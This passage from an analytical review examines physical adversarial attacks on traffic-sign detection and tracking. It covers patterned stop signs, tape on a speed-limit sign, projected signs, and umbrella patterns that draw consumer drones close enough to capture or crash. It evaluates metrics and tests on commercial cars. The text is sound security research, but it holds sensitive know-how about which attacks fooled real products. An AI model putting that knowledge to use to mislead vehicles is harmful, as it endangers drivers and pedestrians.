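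The researchers then used these detection rates in a driving simulator. In each frame, a program randomly kept or dropped the simulator's own record of the sign, according to the detection rate measured for that distance. The simulated car also used a standard tracker, the planner from Baidu's Apollo, and speed control from OpenPilot, an open-source driver-assistance system. The car made ten runs per setting at 25, 30 and 35 miles per hour, and a run counted as a violation if the car crossed the stop line.

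Component-level success ranged from 5.2% to 71.2%, yet Wang and colleagues report no violations. The next table adds the share of frames in which each detector missed a plain sign, averaged over the same nine bands from the published rates:

| Detector | Attack | Missed, plain sign | Missed, attacked sign | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv2 | RP2 | 66.4% | 71.2% | 4.8 points |
| YOLOv3 | SIB | 44.5% | 53.1% | 8.6 points |
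| YOLOv3 | FTE | 44.5% | 53.3% | 8.8 points |
| YOLOv5 | FTE | 26.0% | 41.0% | 15.0 points |
| Faster R-CNN | SIB | 0% | 5.2% | 5.2 points |

YOLOv2 never detected the plain sign from more than 20 metres away, so the attack did not cause most of the misses counted in its 71.2% success rate against that model. The attack on YOLOv5 added the most misses, although its success rate is only the fourth highest of the five.

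### Why the car stopped anyway

A car travelling at speed v that brakes with deceleration a needs a distance of v²/(2a) to stop. For firm braking at 6 m/s², this gives:

| Speed | Braking distance |
|---|---|
| 25 mph (11.2 m/s) | 10.4 m |
| 30 mph (13.4 m/s) | 15.0 m |
| 35 mph (15.6 m/s) | 20.4 m |

Hiding the sign works only if the tracker has no record of it when the car reaches its braking distance. An attack that hides the sign only from farther away fails if the car detects the sign before it has to brake. Hiding the sign only at closer range is too late, because the car is already braking or can no longer stop in time.

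SIB's attack on YOLOv3 was weak at that point. Between 20 and 25 metres it cut the detection rate from 80.1% to 38.2%, but between 15 and 20 metres YOLOv3 still detected the sign in 90.4% of frames. At 30 mph the car covers those last 5 metres in about 0.37 seconds, or seven frames at 20 frames per second. With the Apollo setting described earlier, the tracker drops the sign only after six consecutive misses. If misses are independent between frames, the chance of missing the sign in six given frames at this range is 0.096⁶, less than one in a million.

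The absence of violations depends on how hard the car can brake. Wang and colleagues also tried a gentler deceleration of 3.4 m/s², which raises the braking distance at 35 mph to 36 metres. At 30 metres and beyond, YOLOv5 missed the sign in at least 96% of frames under the FTE attack. With gentle braking, the attacked car crossed the line in 20% of runs with Apollo's tracker setting and in 50% with a setting from Autoware, which registers an object after three detections and drops it after five misses. The attack may not account for all of these violations, because YOLOv5 also missed the plain sign in nearly half of the frames between 30 and 35 metres, and the paper gives no violation rate for a plain sign under gentle braking.

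Some cars in the simulation apparently failed to stop even without an attack. Wang and colleagues limited a later comparison to settings in which the car always stopped for a plain sign, which left out YOLOv2 at 30 and 35 mph and YOLOv3 at 35 mph. The omission of YOLOv2 at 35 mph makes sense, because the car would have to start braking before YOLOv2 could detect the sign.

The simulation may also have understated the violations because it dropped detections at random, using only the rate for each distance and discarding the order of the misses. In real footage, a shadow or an awkward angle could make the detector miss the sign in enough consecutive frames for the tracker to lose it.

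### An attack designed around the whole car

Wang and colleagues then redesigned RP2 and FTE. Instead of treating all distances alike, they concentrated on the stretch of road where hiding the sign could still change whether the car stopped. They printed and filmed the new signs and repeated the simulation:

| Detector | Speed | Violations, original attack | Violations, redesigned attack |
|---|---|---|---|
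| YOLOv2 | 25 mph | 0% | 100% |
| YOLOv3 | 25 mph | 0% | 40% |
| YOLOv3 | 30 mph | 0% | 100% |
| YOLOv5 | 25 mph | 0% | 10% |
| YOLOv5 | 30 mph | 0% | 80% |
| YOLOv5 | 35 mph | 0% | 100% |

The average increase is about 70 percentage points. The attacks were least effective at 25 mph, because a car at that speed can wait until it is close to the sign before braking, and these patterns work poorly at close range. Even the 10% for YOLOv5 required a further change to the pattern.

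Component-level success, the average share of frames in which the attack fooled the detector, rose much less, from 71.2% to 87.8% for YOLOv2, from 53.3% to 70.4% for YOLOv3 and from 41.0% to 62.3% for YOLOv5. An intermediate version of the attack on YOLOv2 fooled the detector in 74.2% of frames on average, only three points more than the original, yet it caused violations in 90% of runs. Judged by component-level success alone, the two attacks would have seemed about equally dangerous.

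The attacker does not seem to need to know the exact settings of the target's tracker. Across three tracker settings and two levels of braking, the redesigned attack on YOLOv5 caused violations in about 98% of runs at 35 mph, compared with 18% for the original. The attack still used white-box access to the detector, and the tests did not involve a real car.

The reassuring result for the original stop-sign attacks does not extend to pedestrians. When Wang and colleagues simulated a published attack that uses a patterned T-shirt to hide the wearer from the detector, the car hit the pedestrian in 47% of runs on average, and in 82% after they redesigned the attack. They added the patterns to the footage digitally, so these rates do not reflect the printing losses described in the previous section. They also give no collision rate for a pedestrian in ordinary clothes, so it is unclear how many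 of the collisions the attack caused. This matters most for YOLOv2, which was late to detect a plain stop sign.

### Systems that memorise signs

A tracker drops an object soon after the detections stop, typically within three seconds, but some products keep traffic signs for much longer. In *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024), led by the same researcher as the simulation, inferred from tests of commercial cars that several use what the paper calls spatial memorisation. Once such a system detects a sign, it stores the sign's type and location until the car has passed that place, however long that takes.

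Memorisation makes hiding attacks less effective and appearing attacks more effective. Suppose an attack always fails in the first half of the approach and always works in the second, so that it fools the detector in 50% of frames. A hiding attack would never succeed against the system, because the system detects the sign in the first half and memorises it. An appearing attack would always succeed, because the system memorises the false sign.

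More generally, let the approach contain m moments at which the system could memorise a sign, and let x be the chance that the attack fools the detector at any one of them. If the moments are independent, a hiding attack succeeds only by winning all m:

hiding = xᵐ

An appearing attack fails only if it loses all m, which has a probability of (1 − x)ᵐ, so:

appearing = 1 − (1 − x)ᵐ

For an attack that works 80% of the time at each of five moments:

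hiding = 0.8⁵ ≈ 33%

appearing = 1 − 0.2⁵ ≈ 99.97%

At x = 0.5, the difference between the two is:

1 − 0.5ᵐ − 0.5ᵐ = 1 − 2¹⁻ᵐ

The difference is 50 percentage points for two moments and about 94 for five. These are the largest possible differences for each m, although the paper describes them as minimums. The difference shrinks as x moves away from 0.5 and disappears at 0, where an attack never works, and at 1, where it always does.

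In practice, success varies with distance, and the number of moments depends on the car's speed. Wang, Xie and colleagues define d as the distance from which the detector can normally detect the sign, v as the speed, and t as the shortest time the system needs to memorise a sign. The car covers a distance of vt in that time, so the approach contains m = d/(vt) moments. If researchers have measured the attack's success f₁ to fₙ in n equal distance bands, each band contains m/n moments, and the formulas become:

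hiding = (f₁ × f₂ × … × fₙ)^(d/(nvt))

appearing = 1 − [(1 − f₁) × (1 − f₂) × … × (1 − fₙ)]^(d/(nvt))

If every band has the same success rate x, these reduce to the simpler formulas.

The result is very sensitive to t. At a detection distance of 30 metres and a speed of 30 mph, an attack that fools the detector 80% of the time in every band hides the sign in 61% of approaches if the system needs a full second to memorise it, because the approach contains about 2.2 moments. If the system needs half a second, the approach contains 4.5 moments and the rate is 37%. At 0.05 seconds, a single frame at 20 frames per second, the rate is about 0.005%. The commercial cars that memorised signs did so after seeing them for one second, which gives only an upper limit for t. The researchers therefore averaged their scores over 20 values of t from 0.05 to 1 second and over speeds of 25, 30 and 35 mph.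 These averages help to compare attacks, but they do not predict how often an attack will succeed against a particular car.

### Published attacks under the new metrics

With these formulas, Wang, Xie and colleagues rescored printed stop signs filmed outdoors at up to 30 metres. In the white-box tests, each attack faced the detector it was computed on:

| Attack | Detector | Average share of frames fooled | System-level hiding |
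|---|---|---|---|
| RP2 | YOLOv2 | 56.8% | 6.6% |
| SIB | YOLOv3 | 87.1% | 45.1% |
| FTE | YOLOv5 | 47.5% | 5.2% |

The score for RP2 uses the same detection rates as the simulation study. Those rates gave a success rate of 71.2% when averaged over distances up to 45 metres, and they give 56.8% when averaged up to 30 metres. The product in the formula is much less sensitive to the maximum distance, because a distance band in which the detector always misses the sign only multiplies the product by one. SIB's sign was evidently a new and much stronger version, since it fooled YOLOv3 in 87.1% of frames over the first 30 metres, compared with about 30% for the version in the simulation.

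FTE lost so much because it rarely worked in one distance range. It hid the sign in only 3.1% of frames at 15 to 20 metres, where a system that memorises detected signs would almost certainly store the sign, compared with 88.9% at up to 5 metres and 74.5% at 25 to 30 metres.

The researchers also tested the signs on six other detectors, including YOLOv8, DETR and two versions of Faster R-CNN. In this transfer test, the average success rate was 39.1% when measured by frame but 12.6% at the system level. Oddly, RP2 (14.5%) and FTE (11.0%) scored higher in this test than against the detectors they were computed on. One or two of the six detectors may have missed the sign at nearly every distance, which would raise the average, but the paper reports only averages across all six.

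Appearing attacks, by contrast, were more successful at the system level than frame by frame. SIB's white-box hiding attack fooled about three times the share of frames that its appearing attack did, but at the system level the appearing attack succeeded in 87.6% of cases and the hiding attack in 45.1%. In the transfer test, the appearing attack succeeded in 64.2% of cases and the hiding attack in 12.4%. Refining an appearing attack may therefore bring little benefit at the system level. One published refinement, designed to make a false sign work at more distances, raised RP2's average success from under 70% to over 80% of frames, but raised its system-level score only from 98.2% to 100%.

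The hiding score suits a system that displays the speed limit, because detecting the sign just before passing it is early enough. It is less suitable for a car that has to brake. RP2 was least effective at 5 to 10 metres, where it hid the sign in only 10.0% of frames, and this sharply lowers its score. But a car travelling at 30 mph that first detects a stop sign 8 metres away cannot stop in time, so the score understates the danger of the attack for this car.

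### Whether the moments are independent

Multiplying the probabilities is correct only if success at one moment is independent of success at the next. The formula accounts for differences in distance, but not for the light, viewing angle and background that consecutive frames share. If low sun on the sign helps the attack at 25 metres, it probably helps at 20 metres too.

Positive correlation of this kind makes hiding easier and appearing harder than the formulas predict. Take the attack with x = 0.8 and m = 5 again, and suppose that on half of all approaches the light decides all five moments together, while on the other half they are independent:

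hiding = ½ × 0.80 + ½ × 0.33 ≈ 56%

appearing = ½ × 0.80 + ½ × 0.9997 ≈ 90%

| | Independent moments | Half of approaches decided by the light | All approaches decided by the light |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hiding | 33% | 56% | 80% |
| Appearing | 99.97% | 90% | 80% |

With complete dependence, the two attacks no longer differ, and the average share of fooled frames is the right measure. Negative correlation would have the opposite effect on both scores, but there is less reason to expect it on a single approach.

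The metric also assumes that frames are completely dependent within a moment and completely independent between moments. If a system needs half a second to memorise a sign, each moment contains about ten frames at 20 frames per second. The metric uses the share of fooled frames as the chance that the attack succeeds for the whole moment, which is exact if the attack fools either all ten frames or none. Real video is unlikely to change so abruptly from one moment to the next. Filming whole approaches and keeping the frames in order would show how strong the correlation is, because researchers could then count the approaches in which the system would have memorised the sign.

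Some of the conclusions hold even if success at one moment is not independent of success at another. An attack's chance of succeeding at every moment is no higher than its chance at the hardest moment, and its chance of succeeding at least once is no lower than its chance at the easiest. So if hiding and appearing attacks are equally likely to succeed at each moment, hiding an object, which requires success at every moment, is never easier than making one appear, which requires only one success.

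The same limit applies to the rescored attacks. At the speeds tested, a vehicle crosses a 5-metre band in 0.3 to 0.45 seconds. If the system can memorise a sign in that time, an attack cannot succeed more often than it does in its weakest band, which is 10.0% for RP2 and 3.1% for FTE. The published 5.2% for FTE is higher because it includes longer memorisation times, during which the vehicle crosses several bands and the weakest one counts for less. SIB's success rate was at least 56.6% in every band, so correlation could raise its 45.1% by several points.

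## What tests on commercial systems found

An attack that fools a car on the market supports premises B (transfer), C (physical survival) and D (system failure) together for that car, which makes premise A unnecessary. A failed attack is harder to interpret because researchers usually see only the dashboard, so they can't tell whether the pattern failed to transfer, lost its effect in print, or fooled the detector in too few frames.

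When researchers compute a pattern on a public detector and try it unchanged on a product, they directly test whether results on public models hold for products. If they adjust the pattern on the product until it works, or make it without using a model, they may find a real weakness, but not one that a public detector predicted.

### Thirty combinations on four cars

Wang, Xie and colleagues, whose memorisation metrics the previous section described, tested four borrowed or rented cars from model years 2023 and 2024. Under an agreement with the manufacturers, they list five candidate models (Tesla Model 3, Toyota Camry, Nissan Sentra, Mazda CX-30 and Hyundai Tucson) without saying which four they tested. They call the cars C1 to C4. C1 recognises stop signs, C3 and C4 recognise speed limits, and C2 recognises both, so there were five functions to attack.

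The researchers chose RP2, SIB and FTE because earlier papers had shown that these hiding attacks could transfer in the physical world. They computed each attack on YOLOv5 and Faster R-CNN. For stop signs, they downloaded both detectors with COCO weights. COCO has no speed limit class, so for the 25 mph sign they trained the same two designs on ARTS, a dataset of US traffic signs. Three attacks on two detectors gave six patterns per sign and, with five functions, 30 combinations.

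The researchers rebuilt all three attacks with advice from the original teams. Against the detectors used in the original papers, the rebuilt attacks had success rates of 60.5% for RP2 (63.5% in the original paper), 84.5% for SIB (originally 60.5%) and 98.7% for FTE (originally 98.8%). Poor copies are therefore not an obvious explanation for the failures that followed, though a copy can match the original on one detector and still transfer differently to other detectors.

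The tests took place on the roof of a parking structure on sunny afternoons. Each car approached from about 50 metres at 5 mph, the speed limit there, three times per combination. An attack succeeded if the car did not display the stop sign before passing it, or the speed limit as it passed. All the cars displayed the plain signs in every run. They can't have got them from a map, because the signs were on the roof only for the experiment.

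| Function | Surrogates' training data | Patterns that hid the sign |
|---|---|---|
| C1, stop sign | COCO | 0 of 6 |
| C2, stop sign | COCO | 2 of 6 |
| C2, speed limit | ARTS | 0 of 6 |
| C3, speed limit | ARTS | 0 of 6 |
| C4, speed limit | ARTS | 0 of 6 |

The two successful patterns were RP2 computed on Faster R-CNN and SIB computed on YOLOv5. Each worked in all three runs, and the other 28 combinations failed in all three. The overall success rate was 6.67% (2/30), compared with an average transfer rate of 51.6% in the original papers.

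This comparison exaggerates the difference between cars and research detectors. The 6.67% is a share of whole approaches, while papers on these attacks generally report shares of frames. In the rescoring on research detectors described earlier, changing only the unit lowered the result from 39.1% to 12.6%, so the difference in units can explain much of the gap.

The published transfer rates also poorly predicted which attacks would work. FTE had the highest rate, 89.8%, but fooled none of the cars, while RP2 had the lowest, 18.9%, but hid the stop sign from C2 every time.

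Only the 12 stop-sign combinations bear on unmodified COCO detectors, and two of them succeeded. A pattern computed on a downloaded model can therefore fool a recent car, but most such patterns failed on these two cars at this speed.

### How far the two successes reach

Three failures are weak evidence about any single combination, because an attack that hid the sign on 60% of approaches would still fail three times in a row about 6% of the time (0.4³). But the 28 failed combinations add up to 84 runs without a success, so it is very unlikely that many of them had a success rate that high. Wang, Xie and colleagues point out that earlier tests on cars had tried each attack only once. They calculate that 30 runs per sign would have taken at least ten hours per car, during which the lighting would have changed completely.

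The average of 6.67% comes entirely from C2's stop-sign function, without which it would be 0 of 24. A fifth car with a stop-sign function as vulnerable as C2's would have raised the average to 4 of 36, or 11%. The researchers nevertheless estimate that their results apply to at least 33.2% of the sign-recognition systems sold in the US in 2023. That figure includes all sales by the five candidate brands, even the one they did not test, and assumes that one model represents everything its brand sells, so it would be more reasonable as an upper limit.

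Whether an attack worked depended on the surrogate detector used to compute it. RP2 worked only when computed on Faster R-CNN, and SIB only on YOLOv5. If the researchers had tested only the opposite pairings, they would have found no successes and might have concluded that COCO detectors are useless for attacking these cars.

The study included no plain stickers for comparison, so covering part of the sign may have contributed to the two successes. C2 displayed the stop sign in every run with the other four patterns, so coverage is unlikely to be the whole explanation unless those patterns covered much less of the sign.

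It is unclear why C2 was vulnerable to attacks that had transferred to research detectors less than half the time. Wang, Xie and colleagues suggest that its maker may still use an older design, because new ones take years to reach production, or may have tried to reduce false alarms. The maker could do that by setting a high confidence threshold, which would make signs easier to hide. The researchers could not test either explanation without access to the software.

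### Whether memorisation explains the failures

Wang, Xie and colleagues propose that a major reason so few attacks worked is that some cars memorise signs, so a hiding attack has to work throughout the approach. To find out which cars do this, they showed each one a sign for one to three seconds, hid it for 20 to 60 seconds, and then drove past the spot. C2, C3 and C4 behaved in every run as if the sign were still there, while C1 never did.

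The results for the individual cars do not fit this explanation well. C1 doesn't memorise signs, yet none of the six patterns fooled it in 18 runs, so something else must have protected it. C2 was the only car that any pattern fooled, even though it does memorise signs.

The explanation may still be partly right because of how attacks were scored. An attack on C1 failed if the car displayed the stop sign before passing it, so a brief detection may have been enough to make the attack fail, even without memorisation. Attacking C1 would then have been almost as hard as attacking the other cars.

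The low speed also made hiding harder. If a system needs one second to memorise a sign, the number of moments at which it could do so over 50 metres is:

at 5 mph (2.24 m/s): 50 / 2.24 ≈ 22.4

at 35 mph (15.6 m/s): 50 / 15.6 ≈ 3.2

Suppose an attack works 90% of the time at each moment, and the moments are independent. Its chance of hiding the sign for the whole approach is then:

at 5 mph: 0.9²²·⁴ ≈ 9%

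at 35 mph: 0.9³·² ≈ 71%

The cars started from farther away than they could detect a plain sign, so the true number of moments was somewhat smaller at both speeds. Even so, if memorisation works as the researchers believe, some attacks that failed on the roof might succeed on an ordinary road, so the test cannot establish that hiding attacks are harmless at 35 mph.

The same calculation makes the two successes more impressive. An attack with a 9% chance of success per approach would succeed three times in a row less than once in a thousand tries, so RP2 and SIB must have hidden the sign from C2 almost continuously. Under this model, they should do at least as well at higher speeds.

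As further support, Wang, Xie and colleagues compare the results on cars with the 12.6% from their rescoring. But they calculated the 12.6% for speeds of 25 to 35 mph. At 5 mph and over 30 metres, the distance they used for the rescoring, there are about 13.4 one-second moments. A pattern that worked 39.1% of the time at each of them would hide the sign on about three approaches in a million:

0.391¹³·⁴ ≈ 0.000003

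At 5 mph, the model therefore predicts that nearly every pattern will fail, except those that fool a detector almost every time. The all-or-nothing results fit this prediction, but they would also fit a simpler explanation, that most of the patterns did not transfer and each car produced the same result three times because it passed the same sign in the same light.

Poor transfer would be unsurprising, since many patterns in the earlier transfer studies lost most of their effect on other detectors. Repeating the runs at 35 mph on a closed track would help distinguish poor transfer from memorisation, because only memorisation predicts a large rise in successful hiding. Testing appearing attacks on the same cars would also help, since memorisation makes them more likely to succeed.

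### An appearing attack on two cars

All 30 combinations were hiding attacks. Ma, Wang and colleagues tried an appearing attack on two production cars, also unnamed, in *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving* (2025). Their method, DiffSign, uses a text-to-image model to make pictures that are meant to look like street art or a logo to people but like a particular traffic sign to a detector.

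The researchers drove each car past the printed pictures ten times per scenario on a sunny afternoon, with the picture either straight ahead or to one side. A person in the back seat watched the displays. Between runs, they drove the car away from the site and made sure that the previous detection had cleared. In 97% of the runs, the car displayed the false sign, either a speed limit of 5 km/h or a "Children Crossing" warning.

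This is far above 6.67%, and we would expect a higher figure with memorisation. But the two studies used different cars, signs and methods, so memorisation may not be the reason for the difference. DiffSign's speed-limit picture also fooled YOLOv5 in 98% of frames and Faster R-CNN in 84% outdoors, at distances up to 30 metres. A picture like this would probably have worked well on a car without memorisation too.

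The speed-limit result comes from a YOLOv5 detector that Ma and colleagues trained on TT100K, a public dataset of Chinese traffic signs, rather than on COCO. They also made a stop-sign picture with COCO weights but did not use it on the cars, one of which cannot recognise stop signs. The test is therefore evidence about transfer from a public design trained on public sign images.

Some of the cars' errors may resemble human ones. Ma and colleagues asked 121 people whether various images contained a real sign, and 90% said yes for genuine signs, compared with 21% for DiffSign's pictures. A car might accept a picture with enough of a sign's shape and lettering to mislead one person in five, even if the car has no weakness peculiar to neural networks. Driving the cars past ordinary street art with a similar shape and colours would show how much of the effect came from the way DiffSign computes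 its pictures.

The cars only displayed the false signs, so these runs do not show whether a car would brake for one. In a driving simulator, DiffSign's stop-sign picture made the car stop in all ten runs, while three versions of earlier attacks never did. According to Ma and colleagues, the earlier patterns failed because the car was too close to react by the time it detected them.

### One earlier success with FTE

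Jia, Lu and colleagues (2022), who introduced FTE in *Fooling the Eyes of Autonomous Vehicles*, ran their own test on one unnamed car of model year 2021 that recognises only speed limits. They altered one 40 km/h sign so that the car would miss it and another so that the car would mistake it for a different sign. The car normally shows a limit after passing the sign, but it did not show 40 after passing either of these.

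Jia and colleagues computed both patterns on a YOLOv5 model they had trained on TT100K, so the attacks again transferred from a public design and public sign images, though the classes did not come from COCO. Wang, Xie and colleagues confirmed with Jia's team that it had tried each attack once. A single success shows that the attack can work on that car but gives almost no information about how often, because an attack that works on a quarter of the car's approaches has a 25% chance of succeeding on its only trial.

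In the later study, the rebuilt FTE failed in all 30 runs, which covered ten combinations. The two studies used different cars, signs and training data, so their results do not contradict each other. Together they show that an attack's success on one car is weak evidence that it will work on another. Anyone relying on the 2022 test alone would have expected the attack to threaten cars in general.

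Jia and colleagues also argue that hiding attacks transfer better than appearing attacks, because a hiding pattern only has to destroy a sign's features, while an appearing pattern has to imitate them. When they filmed the signs from a moving vehicle and ran their own YOLOv5 on the video, hiding worked in 96% of frames and appearing in 60%. Their argument may be correct for single frames, but it is unclear which attack is the greater threat to a car that memorises signs, because even 60% could be more than enough to make the car register a false one.

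### A strip of tape and a Mobileye camera

The security company McAfee had caused a real car to accelerate two years earlier. According to *Model Hacking ADAS to Pave Safer Roads for Autonomous Vehicles* (2020), its researchers began with image classifiers, which name the traffic sign in a picture without having to locate it. They designed stickers that made a classifier connected to a webcam misread a sign, then tried them on a 2016 Tesla Model S and Model X, whose cameras contained the EyeQ3 chip from Mobileye, a supplier to many carmakers.

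The stickers worked almost immediately. The researchers removed them step by step to see when the effect would stop, and ended with a single short strip of tape that made the camera read a 35 mph sign as 85. This means they adjusted the final design on the product itself. Tests on their own classifier had not indicated that so little tape would be enough, as it had remained accurate with stickers in random places.

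The Register's *Researchers trick Tesla into massively breaking the speed limit* (2020) reports 125 trials on the Model X over four days, with several sticker designs. The camera misread the sign as 85 mph in 25 of the 43 trials with the single strip (58%). If the trials were independent, the true rate was probably between 43% and 72%. The driver had to switch on adaptive cruise control after the misreading, and the car then always adopted the false limit. In the demonstration, the driver braked at about 50 mph.

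This test is stronger evidence for premise D than the other car tests because the misread sign changed how the car moved, not only what it displayed. The effect on safety was probably still limited. According to The Register, the researchers thought that a driver would notice the acceleration and that collision avoidance might prevent a crash.

According to MIT Technology Review's *Hackers can trick a Tesla into accelerating by 50 miles per hour*, Mobileye said that a person could also read the altered sign as 85 and that it did not consider this an attack. The company added that the camera was not designed for autonomous driving, and that autonomous vehicles would check cameras against other sources, such as maps.

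McAfee, by contrast, reports that many people who saw the sign did not notice any alteration. Both claims could be true, since someone who sees nothing suspicious might still misread the number. Researchers could test this by showing drivers the sign for a second or two and asking them the speed limit. If many read 85, McAfee's trial would be evidence of an ordinary reading error and would have little to do with adversarial patterns. Mobileye's point about maps concerns future vehicles and does not change the result for a Tesla that set its speed from the camera's reading.

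Newer products did not appear to share the weakness. McAfee tested a 2020 vehicle with Mobileye's latest camera and found no misreading, but described this testing as "very limited". Mobileye also said that its newer cameras handled such signs. The Teslas on sale at the time had no Mobileye camera, and Fortune (2020) reported, citing McAfee, that they apparently did not depend on sign recognition. This may no longer be true, because Wang, Xie and colleagues list Tesla among the brands whose cars recognise signs with a camera.

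McAfee concludes from the test that an attack developed on an accessible model will transfer to a closed product if the features and properties of the attack are similar enough. This is hard to use for prediction because outsiders cannot measure the similarity before they try the attack. A shared manufacturer did not guarantee transfer either, since the unaffected 2020 camera and the vulnerable one came from the same company.

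The test also has little bearing on COCO detectors. It began with sign classifiers, and the system mistook one speed limit for another, an error a COCO model cannot make.

### Projected signs

An attacker can mislead some products without using any model. Nassi, Nassi and colleagues tested the Mobileye 630 PRO in *Spoofing Mobileye 630's Video Camera Using a Projector*. The device is a camera and small display that owners add to their cars, and it warns the driver but does not control the car. They projected ordinary speed-limit signs onto a screen and drove a Renault Captur towards it at about 25 km/h.

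The device accepted the projected signs even in the wrong colours, but rejected all seven versions with the wrong shape. The researchers also made 20 drives in every hour of the day and found that the projection could work at any hour, though it worked best in the evening and at night. In a demonstration on a city street with a 30 km/h limit, a drone carrying the projector cast a sign onto a building, and the device displayed a limit of 90 km/h.

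The device seems to have some protection against implausible speed limits, though not a complete one. The researchers projected 21 limits, nearly all of them values that no real sign would show, and according to their table the device ignored 15. It displayed 5 for a projected 5, rounded three others down to the nearest ten, such as 71 to 70, and displayed 110 for both 180 and 190. The paper's conclusion that the device does not ignore incorrect signs but reads them as similar real ones is therefore too strong.

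These are appearing attacks in the broad sense, but they don't depend on a weakness of neural networks. A person would also recognise the projection as a sign, and might reject it only because it is projected on a wall. The experiment shows that the device did not check whether a sign was a solid object in a sensible place. A more accurate detector would not fix this, because the false warning comes from reading the projected number correctly.

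In *MobilBye*, an earlier version of the study, Nassi, Ben-Netanel and colleagues (2019) suggested comparing the camera's reading with a map of known signs, or adding a sensor that can tell a flat image from a solid sign. They noted that an attacker could defeat the sensor by building a solid sign. An up-to-date map would catch a false limit of 90 on a 30 km/h street whether it came from a projector, a DiffSign picture or a strip of tape.

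### Drones that follow a person

Consumer drones offer another way to test a complete product, because their movement shows whether an attack has worked. In *FlyTrap*, Xie, Fakih and colleagues (2025) attacked drones that follow a chosen person. These drones use a single-object tracker, a model that receives a picture of the target and looks for it in later frames. Unlike a COCO detector, the tracker needs no list of classes.

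Drones that follow a person commonly keep a constant distance by keeping the box around the person at a constant size. An object's height in the image is inversely proportional to its distance. If a drone is following someone from 10 metres and a pattern makes the tracker draw the box at half the person's height, the drone responds as if the person had moved away. It flies closer until the box regains its original size, at 5 metres.

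Xie and colleagues put such a pattern on an umbrella, which the person can open towards the drone. They first tested it on a drone they had built, with full access to its tracker, and reported a 100% success rate in pulling the drone close enough to capture it, interfere with its sensors or make it crash. They then tested three commercial drones whose software they did not know: the DJI Mini 4 Pro, the DJI NEO and the HoverAir X1. The attack also made these drones follow at a shorter distance, and the demonstrations ended in captures or crashes.

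Premise D is easier to satisfy here than in the stop-sign tests. A car's tracker can keep following an object through a few missed detections, but a drone that uses the size of the box to adjust its distance moves when that size is consistently wrong. As the drone flies closer, the pattern also appears larger in its camera. The attack can therefore work even if the drone still detects the person, and a test that counted only missed detections would not have revealed it.

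The result shows that a pattern computed on accessible models can affect closed products from more than one manufacturer. Those models were trackers, so the result does not show that patterns computed on COCO detectors fool drones. The design of the control software may have helped the attack, since an attacker who knows that drones regulate the size of the bounding box can tell which error to aim for without knowing the model.

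### The tests compared

Only the stop-sign half of the four-car study generated its attacks from unmodified COCO detectors, so it has its own row in the table.

| Product and study | Source of the attack | Trials | Success | What the result supports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop-sign functions of two cars, Wang, Xie and colleagues | YOLOv5 and Faster R-CNN with COCO weights | 12 combinations, 3 runs each | 2 combinations, both on one car | A pattern from a public detector can fool a recent car, but most of those tested did not |
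| Speed-limit functions of three cars, Wang, Xie and colleagues | the same designs trained on ARTS | 18 combinations, 3 runs each | none | These patterns are unlikely to work reliably at 5 mph in sunshine |
| Two cars, Ma and colleagues | for the speed limit, YOLOv5 trained on TT100K, with a text-to-image model | 10 runs per scenario | 97% | A computed picture can reliably make these cars display a false sign |
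| One 2021 car, Jia and colleagues | YOLOv5 trained on TT100K | 1 run for each of two attacks | both | The attacks can work on this car, at an unknown rate |
| Mobileye EyeQ3 in a 2016 Tesla, McAfee | sign classifiers, then adjusted on the product | 43 with one tape design | 25 (58%) | This older camera often misread one altered sign, and the car could act on it |
| Mobileye 630 PRO, Nassi and colleagues | no model | 20 drives in each hour of the day | possible at all hours, best after dark | The device accepted projected signs as real |
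| Three consumer drones, Xie and colleagues | single-object trackers | black-box tests on each model | shorter following distance, with captures or crashes | Patterns from accessible trackers can affect closed products |
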